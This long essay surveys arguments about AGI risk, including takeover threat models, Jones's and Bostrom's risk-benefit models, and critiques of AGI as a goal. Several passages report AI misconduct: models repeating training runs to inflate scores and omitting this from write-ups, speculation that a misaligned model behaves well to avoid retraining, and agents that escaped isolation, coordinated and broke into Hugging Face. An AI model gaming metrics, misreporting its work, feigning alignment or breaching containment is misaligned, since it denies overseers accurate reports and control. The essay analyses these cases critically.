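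The misuser could also be a government. Anyone who tries to seize a country needs soldiers who will fire on crowds and officials who will carry out unlawful orders, and many coups and dictatorships have failed because enough of these people refused. In 1997 Mark Gubrud expected machines to remove this check on war, and they could remove it just as easily at home. Better alignment, in the sense of making AI obey its user, would help with the paperclip maximiser, which ignores its owner's wishes, but it would make this danger worse because the AI would follow a dictator's orders more reliably.

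Growiec and Prettner argue that one AI system's small lead could grow until it dominated the rest, because software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost and the best system could spread to all available hardware. The people who controlled that system would then dominate everyone else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower disaster that nobody sets out to cause. Amodei's worry that governments will listen less to people whose work the economy no longer needs is one part of it. Companies and culture also serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people, and AI could weaken that dependence even if no laws changed. Countries that live off oil show how this might go, since their governments depend less on citizens' work and taxes, and many give citizens little say.

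Each step would be reasonable for whoever took it. Suppose a bank requires its staff to approve every loan, while a rival lets AI do it in seconds at a tenth of the cost. The first bank loses customers until it copies its rival. Growiec and Prettner expect such competition to push people out of important decisions throughout the economy. Losses in one area would also make it harder to resist losses in another. People with no economic power, for example, would have less political influence and so less chance of passing laws to protect their incomes.

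People could try to stop the process by voting while they still have power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a country that held back would fall behind others, and because the harm might not be clear until people had lost much of their influence. Their argument that there would be pressure toward such a loss is persuasive. Their claim that the loss would be permanent and nearly complete is less so, since a slow process gives voters and governments many chances to respond.

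### Objections to the argument about control

Yann LeCun has long argued that the fear of rebellious machines confuses intelligence with the wish to dominate. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that this wish evolved because our ancestors had to compete to survive, and that machines have no reason to share it because they didn't evolve that way. The objection works well against films in which a computer wakes up and wants revenge, but instrumental convergence doesn't assume an inborn drive. Omohundro's robot has the goal of winning at chess, and it resists being switched off only because that would stop it from winning.

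LeCun has also argued that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards. This is a better reply, but it moves the dispute to Carlsmith's third premise. Engineers can't simply write a safeguard into a model whose goals they don't write. They have to train it in and then find out whether it holds in situations that never came up in training.

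Thompson, an economist, accepts that a superintelligence might be greedy and indifferent to people, but denies that it would necessarily destroy them. Suppose it wants zinc for paperclips, and people own the zinc. If they can punish theft, it will buy the zinc. If they can't, but can escape to a rival superintelligence, it will limit what it takes to avoid driving them away. Even without a rival, a patient superintelligence would leave people enough to keep producing, like an autocrat who lives off taxes. And because nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet, people could threaten to produce only enough for themselves unless it paid in advance. On this view, the worst outcome requires a superintelligence that nobody can punish or escape from and that cares little about the future.

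Thompson's argument depends on people producing more than the superintelligence gives up by leaving them alone. Working horses were worth feeding until tractors became cheap, and after that a farmer's patience didn't help them. A superintelligence with good robots might likewise have a better use for the land, energy and metals that people need. Even if Thompson is right, people would live under a ruler they couldn't remove, and Carlsmith's fifth premise would still be true. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a permanent loss of control.

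Other critics complain that the argument is untestable, because pessimists take misbehavior by AI systems as confirmation and suspect deception when the systems behave well. This is a fair criticism of anyone who can't name a finding that would change their mind, but much of the argument can be tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims, for example that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Thompson cites several experiments in which even rudimentary systems pursued power-seeking subgoals or showed an interest in them. If researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings and kept finding the goals its developers intended, the third premise would become much less plausible.

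Nobody can safely test whether a system that could take over would do so. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see whether he was right, but if he was, they would find out by living through the disaster.

Perhaps the most natural objection is that today's models mostly do as people ask, and hundreds of millions of people use them without meeting anything like Omohundro's robot. How strongly this suggests that the models are well aligned depends on how often a badly aligned model would also behave well. Suppose a model is initially judged equally likely to be well or badly aligned, and that a well-aligned model always behaves well. If a badly aligned model would behave well only 20% of the time, good behaviour raises the probability that the model is well aligned from 50% to 83%. If a badly aligned model would behave well 90% of the time, because it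 understood that misbehaving would get it retrained, the probability rises only to 53%.

Most models so far probably behave well because their training worked, since they haven't been capable enough to keep up a deception for months in front of millions of users. Their good behaviour is therefore evidence that training works on models like them, but weaker evidence that it will work on more capable successors. Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term goals could have good reason to behave well for years after its release, until rebellion became worth the risk.

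Present models aren't completely honest either. In Epoch AI's test, both Sol and Fable 5 repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Records of their reasoning show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and neither explained it clearly in its write-up. The models pursued the score instead of the discovery it was supposed to measure. This is a small example of what the third premise predicts, though it is very far from seizing power.

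### The July 2026 incident

A more serious example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but hundreds of them communicated and joined the attack. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how they behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The incident fits instrumental convergence. Nobody is likely to have trained the agents to want access to another company's computers for its own sake, so they probably sought it as a means to something else. The incident also shows that copies of a system can cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend, and that a company with strong reasons to contain its agents can fail to do so. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably have said that such things happened only in thought experiments and artificial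 tests.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI will try to take over the world. The agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to their task. An attack on one platform is very different from an attempt to gain lasting power over people, and the damage was nowhere near the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Lambert (2026) says in *Where I stand on RSI* that the step from incidents like this one to human extinction "feels very religious". That is unfair to Carlsmith, who sets out the steps and gives each a probability, but the incident is relevant to only some of them.

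People also found out what happened and were able to respond. OpenAI has published its findings and says it is strengthening its security, monitoring and alignment work. Carlsmith expected early warnings of this kind and gave them as one of his main reasons for doubting that AI would permanently disempower humanity. Such warnings help only if the corrections also work on the next generation of systems and developers have time to make them before it arrives.

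## How much risk the benefits could justify

The same systems could bring both the cures and the catastrophe, so anyone who takes both seriously has to ask how much risk the benefits justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, and Nick Bostrom have each tried to calculate how high the probability of catastrophe could be before people should refuse to go ahead, without estimating what that probability actually is.

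### When to switch the machine off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g while people run it, but each year has a probability δ of killing everyone. People choose T, the number of years to run it, and if they survive, they keep their higher standard of living permanently. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once.

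Consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the well-being that a person gets from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero, expected well-being is proportional to

e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI for one more year adds about g·c to consumption. Each extra unit is worth u′(c), so the gain is g·c·u′(c). The expected loss is δ·u(c), because with probability δ everyone loses everything. People should stop when the two are equal, which is when

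u(c) / [c·u′(c)] = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that makes a year worth $250,000, or about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. The right side is growth divided by annual risk. People should keep the AI running until the left side rises to equal the right.

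Jones tries growth of 10% a year, about five times the American average, and an annual risk of 1%. The right side is then 10, so the AI should run until the ratio has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption counts as 1, the ratio is 6 + log c, using natural logarithms, so log c has to reach 4:

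- Consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.
- At 10% a year, this takes 4 / 0.10 = 40 years.
- The chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 33%.

"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. People with logarithmic utility who initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption would accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times as rich. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never switch the AI on, because the growth rate is then only five times the risk, and it would have to be more than six times the risk to justify starting.

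The answer reverses at an annual risk of about 1.7%. Jones says that the two risk figures are "completely made up", and nobody could tell a 1% annual risk of an unprecedented event from a 2% one. We therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether to run the AI, but it shows that even people who care a great deal about wealth can't ignore small differences in risk.

### More money or more years

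Logarithmic utility sets no limit on the good that money can do. Someone with this utility would accept any risk of death short of certainty in exchange for infinite wealth, an implication Jones finds unappealing. Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure how fast it falls with a number, γ (gamma), which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who are more averse to risk.

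When γ is 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. It is 6 today, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Under the stopping rule, the AI then runs for four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second model, people take the risk only once, when they start using the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year. These are the highest risks worth taking:

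| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth would raise well-being from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14.3%. But ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway, and at Jones's discount rate this halves the justifiable risk to 7.1%.

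The last column is so much higher because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra televisions do. Jones assumes that AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If every year counted equally, this alone would justify a risk of up to 50%, since a 50% chance of 200 years is worth as much as 100 years for certain. Discounting later years lowers that limit to between 25% and 30%. So for anyone with a γ of 2 or more, the cures that Amodei predicts could justify far more risk than the wealth could.

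People will also disagree about the gamble because some are richer than others. Extra consumption means more to the poor, so in the model they have more reason than the rich to take the risk. The heads of AI companies are very rich, so by this reasoning they should be unusually cautious. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs aren't very averse to risk.

Caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because the loss from extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too. This second result assumes that the death rate would stay at 1% forever without the AI. That is hard to believe over a future long enough to dominate the calculation, since medicine would presumably improve anyway.

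### What prevention is worth

Even if the benefits of advanced AI would justify a large risk of death, people would still have good reason to pay to reduce that risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

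In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can lower it to no less than 0.5%, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

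These figures give no weight to future generations. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the 15.8% becomes 29.5%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That seems right if the risk is anywhere near 1% and money can reduce it at all. The exact percentages are much less reliable because nobody knows how much safety another billion dollars would buy. If spending were a fifth as effective as Jones assumes in the main example, the best amount to spend would be zero.

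### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several critics of AI development have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A person can safely refuse to play roulette, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation will probably die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might save most people from ageing and illness.

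Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch leaves life expectancy unchanged when

(1 − x) · 1,400 = 40,

so x = 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At any lower risk, launching increases life expectancy. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

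The general condition for launching is

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives an average of 40 more years. If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the 33% threshold would rise to 67%.

All this assumes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which in Bostrom's paper means that only the interests of people who already exist count. From an *impersonal* standpoint, the interests of everyone who might live in the future count too. The choice of standpoint greatly affects the comparison with surgery, in which the patient is each living person. Each has a fatal condition, but humanity as a whole doesn't, since new generations have always replaced the old. Apart from other threats to its survival, such as engineered diseases, humanity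 is more like a healthy person deciding whether to pick up the gun.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom therefore adds safety research, which lowers the risk of catastrophe P at a steady rate r. During a year's wait, a share m₀ of people die and miss the chance of a very long life. Everyone else gets a safer launch, as well as the year itself. Bostrom shows that the costs and benefits of waiting balance when

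P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk is higher than this, people should wait, and if it is lower, they should launch. Suppose that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. With the death rates above, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%.

A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The first column of results below comes from the formula, and the waiting times come from Bostrom.

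| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the top row, people should launch at once even if there is a 50% chance that everyone will die, because safety is improving so slowly that many of them would die of other causes before waiting reduced the risk much. This follows from the assumptions, but it means that the worse people are at making AI safe, the more danger they should accept.

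The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives the best time to launch as when the risk has fallen to 48% for someone with ten years left to live, and to 13% for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off, such as the old, the sick and the poor, would usually favour an earlier launch.

Other reasonable adjustments can change the answer completely. Take a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year:

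- With no adjustments, people should launch at once.
- If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years.
- If life after the launch would also be twice as good as now, they should again launch at once.
- If they are also mildly averse to gambling with years of life, they should wait 4.4 years.

Bostrom takes the degree of risk aversion in the last case from studies of how people value longer lives. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately, even though the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy.

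Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research when AGI first exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom's strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. Tests during the pause would show whether to shorten or extend it.

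It makes sense to save most of the caution for this stage, because researchers probably learn more from a year of studying the real system than from a year of guessing what it will be like. But the suggested length of the pause is little more than an assumption. Most of the pauses in Bostrom's main table for this model last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are exactly the points at which he assumes progress slows down. After 1.3 years, the 50% risk in the example would still be about 26%, and most people would not consider a launch at that risk cautious.

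Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, such as driving development underground or into military hands.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most common objection is that Bostrom ignores future generations, although his earlier work emphasized them. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic points out that by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, probably nobody would be alive now.

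Bostrom replies that he considers the person-affecting standpoint only one part of a more complicated morality and wants to find out what it implies by itself. He adds that governments, which run up debts for later generations to pay, behave more as if only living citizens mattered than as if all possible future people mattered equally. The critic answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

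Philosophers take person-affecting views seriously. The best-known objection to these views is the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be barely good, or wait and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. If they don't wait, they seem to have wronged nobody, because the first child would otherwise never have existed. Elliott reports in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that a growing number of philosophers accept this conclusion, and that others have devised person-affecting views that avoid it. Elliott raises a further dilemma for such views.

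The critic's point doesn't require an impersonal standpoint, however, because living people can care about what happens after their deaths. Suppose that a person values humanity's survival as much as W extra years of their own life. Launching then breaks even when

(1 − x) · (1,400 + W) = 40 + W.

If W is 40, the threshold falls only from 97% to 94%, but if W is 10,000, it falls to 12%. With a smaller gain, from 40 years to 60, a W of 40 lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%. Someone who values humanity's future also has more reason to wait, because a delay in which individuals die would still leave humanity its future.

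Another problem is that the model adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch. Killing 96% of humanity for certain would then count as an improvement if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years, because 4% of 1,400 is 56 and people now have only 40. Jones's model likewise treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree.

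A launch would impose the gamble on everyone, whether or not they consent. One could argue that each person gets the same favourable odds because nobody knows in advance who will survive, but that is a reason for individuals to accept the gamble for themselves. It doesn't remove the need for consent, just as a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is clearly a good idea.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes this his main complaint. In *Full speed ahead!*, he concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent. He also doubts that Bostrom has captured what people want. He thinks most people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives,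 and suggests that the wish to protect grandchildren by waiting and the wish to save grandparents by hurrying may roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this still covers only people alive today.

Replying to a similar criticism in the comments, Bostrom says that one can work out what is good for a patient without denying that the patient should decide. He also thinks that the real decision about AI will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process, so it is useful to know which way to nudge it. The first reply is fair but incomplete, because nobody has asked humanity for its consent the way a surgeon can ask a patient.

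Longer lives might also come without AGI. The 97% threshold assumes that refusing superintelligence leaves people with 40 more years. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from narrow AI, could eventually give them 700, the threshold would be 1 − 700/1,400, or 50%. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. But he treats this as a variation on the model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

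Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so a 97% threshold is not advice to accept a 97% risk. Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others may act on. Bostrom accepts in the comments that people may well quote the paper without its qualifications. He makes this easier than necessary by concluding that surgery, not Russian roulette, is "the appropriate analogy", without repeating there that this holds only if nobody but the living counts.

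### The inputs that decide the answer

The results of Jones's and Bostrom's models depend most on how much longer people would live. If γ is 2 and AI brings only faster growth, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model is almost exactly Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5%. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% exceeds that limit but is well below the 29% that would be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate. The comparison is rough, since an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction, so they would probably consider the risk too high even under Bostrom's limit of 97%.

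Some of the inputs are fairly well known. Governments publish death rates, and economists can estimate how much money people want for taking small risks with their lives. Those estimates may not apply to extinction, because a worker who accepts a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay expects other people to live on if he dies.

Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe, how quickly safety research would lower it, or how long people would live after a successful launch. Expert opinion can't replace a record of past launches, and no such record will exist until the first AGI has been launched.

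People disagree about how much future generations count, how much to discount later years, and whose consent a launch needs. These are disagreements about values, so better measurements would not settle them. The discount rate alone can determine whether a launch is justified. Under Bostrom's assumptions, valuing each year 3% less than the one before lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%.

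Research on ageing could raise or lower the amount of risk worth taking. If researchers showed that only superintelligence could greatly extend life, people alive today would have more reason to take the risk. If researchers greatly extended life with the AI systems they already have, people could wait for a safer launch without giving up most of the years they hoped to gain.

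## The objection that AGI is the wrong goal

Various critics dispute an assumption shared by people who hope for AGI and people who fear it, that its arrival is the event that matters. Some argue that the concept is too confused to serve as a goal, others that talk of AGI mainly benefits the people doing the talking, and others that even very capable machines would change the world slowly, as electricity did. These objections are independent, so someone could think the goal is muddled without doubting the sincerity of the people pursuing it.

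### A poor goal for a field

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) starts from the observation that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to call it good, so any definition of machine intelligence includes a judgement about what is worth doing.

They find such judgements even in definitions that look technical. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing for AGI by sending a machine into an ordinary American home to make coffee. Morris and colleagues' levels leave out physical tasks, so a machine could reach the top level without being able to lift a cup. Many definitions also treat intelligence as skill in reaching any goal, and by that standard Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is very intelligent. If intelligence included judging which goals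 are worth pursuing, an intelligent machine might refuse to make the paperclips or to follow other orders. Engineers have no special authority to decide which of these machines people should want.

Aguilera Briones uses a stronger term from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called some ideas in politics, art and morality *essentially contested*. People who understand the word "democracy" still disagree about which countries are democracies, because the word also expresses approval. If AGI is like this, more evidence will never produce an agreed definition.

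*Unsocial Intelligence* recommends giving more people a say, for example through assemblies of ordinary citizens. Publishing the experts' reasoning would not be enough, as the UN's climate panel illustrates. Developed countries submitted 89% of government reviews of its summary for policymakers, and people without specialist training can't easily tell how the experts' choices affect them.

All three authors also belong to a larger team, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* object to making AGI the single distant aim by which a whole field steers. They list six problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

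| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share an aim |
| Bad science | The goal is so vague that almost any result can count as progress |
| Presumed neutrality | Political and ethical choices pass for technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money decides which goals researchers adopt |
| Generality debt | Researchers promise a general tool and put off deciding what it is for |
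| Exclusion | Affected communities and experts in other fields have no say |

The illusion of consensus is easy to find. Brockman and Huang announced AGI without defining it, and OpenAI has used more than one definition. Its agreement with Microsoft, unlike its charter, counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite. Under that definition, a very good advertising system might qualify as AGI even though a system that cured cancer and gave the cure away would not.

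The goal lottery has a precedent. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, partly for reasons that turned out to be wrong, while companies invested in programs made of hand-written rules. Concentrating a field's money on one approach could repeat the mistake.

Generality debt is a problem even if everyone agrees on a definition of AGI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, point out that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, such as a bridge's maximum load or a drug's recommended dose. A system advertised for any task in any environment has no standard conditions, so nobody can say when the testing is finished.

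Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather the field pursue many specific goals, spread computing power more evenly among different approaches, and involve more kinds of people in choosing the goals. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest benefiting human beings. That aim is no more precise than AGI, and people have been arguing about it for much longer. Their best defence is that researchers have established ways to check whether a particular tool meets its users' needs.

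Other critics propose different replacements. Goldfeder and colleagues would keep a single goal but make it adaptability. They think a goal should be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that each of the main definitions of AGI fails at least one of these tests. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) keeps the term AGI but uses it for a disputed area of research rather than a milestone that the winning company can declare. Earlier, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objected to building autonomous systems that outperform people and preferred systems that help people create and cooperate.

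### Who benefits from the talk

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, focus more on how powerful people use the goal of AGI than on how to repair it. They call claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

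Schmidt's argument is bad whether or not AGI is possible. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet while we wait for AGI, and even if a machine invented a better power station, people would still need time to build it everywhere. Hanna and Bender are right that a promise with no date is a convenient excuse.

Gebru and Torres look instead at the beliefs of the people who first wanted AGI. They group seven of these under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (*TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded). Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to enhance human beings, perhaps until they can live indefinitely. Longtermists think the far future should be a central moral concern. Gebru and Torres argue that the moral outlook behind much of the pursuit of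 AGI is rooted in eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children.

Some of this history is relevant. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 and hoped that people would upload their minds and spread to the stars. But the TESCREAL label covers people who want opposite things. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence, and Goertzel opposes any regulation of AGI. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The origin of an idea is also a poor guide to its merits. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but their methods are still useful for testing drugs.

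### How promises and warnings help to fulfil themselves

Sociologists can study such talk without deciding whether it is true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this as looking *at* the future instead of *into* it, which means studying what people gain in the present by predicting that a technology will arrive.

Suppose the founder of a small company says that a revolutionary battery will be ready in five years. In response, investors provide money, engineers join, and a government starts a research programme, although the battery doesn't exist. Rival companies start their own battery projects to avoid being left behind. Soon none of them can easily stop, because each has told its backers that the battery is coming. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) describes this as promises turning into requirements. Sociologists call such expectations *performative*,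 because voicing them helps bring about what they describe. *Promises, promises, promises* (Making Science Public, 2017) explains that a picture of the future leads people to make investments that bring that future closer.

This doesn't always work. Brown and Michael's main example is transplanting animal organs into humans, where hopes have changed greatly over the years. Enthusiasm can help fund the experiments, but it doesn't affect whether a human body accepts a pig's kidney.

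Warnings can attract money in the same way. A government told that AGI could give its rival military dominance has a reason to pay for its own. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the belief that AGI will transform society creates pressure to build it first. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), who quotes the speech in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, considers the panic about rogue machines and the utopian hype equally misleading. But a warning can also prevent what it describes, as when an engineer's report leads a town to repair its dam, and talk of catastrophe could slow AGI down if listeners respond with regulation instead of a race.

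*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but *deep hype* lasts much longer because its promises are so grand and distant that nobody can check them yet. The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Supporters of a vaguely defined technology can change the promise after a failure and carry on, whereas a technology with a narrow purpose, such as insulin, has trouble recovering. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, which had no agreed definition, in what was then the largest funding round ever for a private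 technology company.

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks frightening predictions add to the hype. Someone who says their product could end civilisation is also saying it is extremely powerful, and can then present themselves as the responsible person to build it. Sam Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers of AI in May 2023. He also had a stake in Worldcoin, a company that offered an identity and finance system for "the age of AI", so he stood to profit from both the problem and a supposed remedy.

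Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds a similar pattern in two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both writers deny being prophets but still make prophecies. They present AGI as the next step in human history, acknowledge risks without becoming less optimistic, and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable. Barkett deliberately does not assess whether the predictions are accurate. The comparison covers only two essays and can't show whether readers believed them, but it fairly describes how they try to persuade.

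The idea of deep hype explains how so much money could flow towards an undefined goal, but it is much weaker evidence that the goal is an illusion. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on selected quotations and misdates an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony when it came out about eight weeks before. Belsunces Gonçalves also asserts that AGI "is not technically feasible", which no study of rhetoric could establish. The same process would occur if the promises were true, just as people raised money for railways by describing journeys that nobody could yet make. Sceptics' predictions can also help to fulfil themselves, because investors may withdraw and cause a crash if enough sceptics call AI a bubble.

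Some of the promises have also turned out to be checkable, such as Altman's forecast that AI would produce new insights in 2026.

### AI as normal technology

Fisher and Severini point out that people should ask whether AGI would transform society at all before asking whether it would help or harm it. They think the answer depends as much on one's view of the history of technology as on computer science. Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that every technology eventually stops improving, but believes each gives way to a faster one, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

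The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from history in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. "Normal" is a slightly misleading word, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool and will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

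Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people discussing AGI tend to conflate. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as language models. *Innovation* is the development of products that use them. *Adoption* is the decision to use those products, which then still have to spread through the economy. Suppose researchers train a model that reads X-rays better than any doctor. A company then has to make it work with hospital records and get a regulator's approval. A hospital has to buy it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Most patients benefit only after most hospitals have done the same. A better model does little to shorten these later stages, so they expected the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings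 and the work.

On this view, little need happen when a model passes somebody's threshold for AGI. The bottleneck objection to Amodei's forecasts for medicine is a special case of this argument, which doesn't assume that the models are weak. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, suggest that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood that view.

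The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and considers work on governance and alignment urgent. Watters (2026) rejects the label from the opposite direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's position had moved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a new research organisation, STABL, and call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology". This concedes less than it appears to, because the 2025 essay had already called electricity both transformative and normal.

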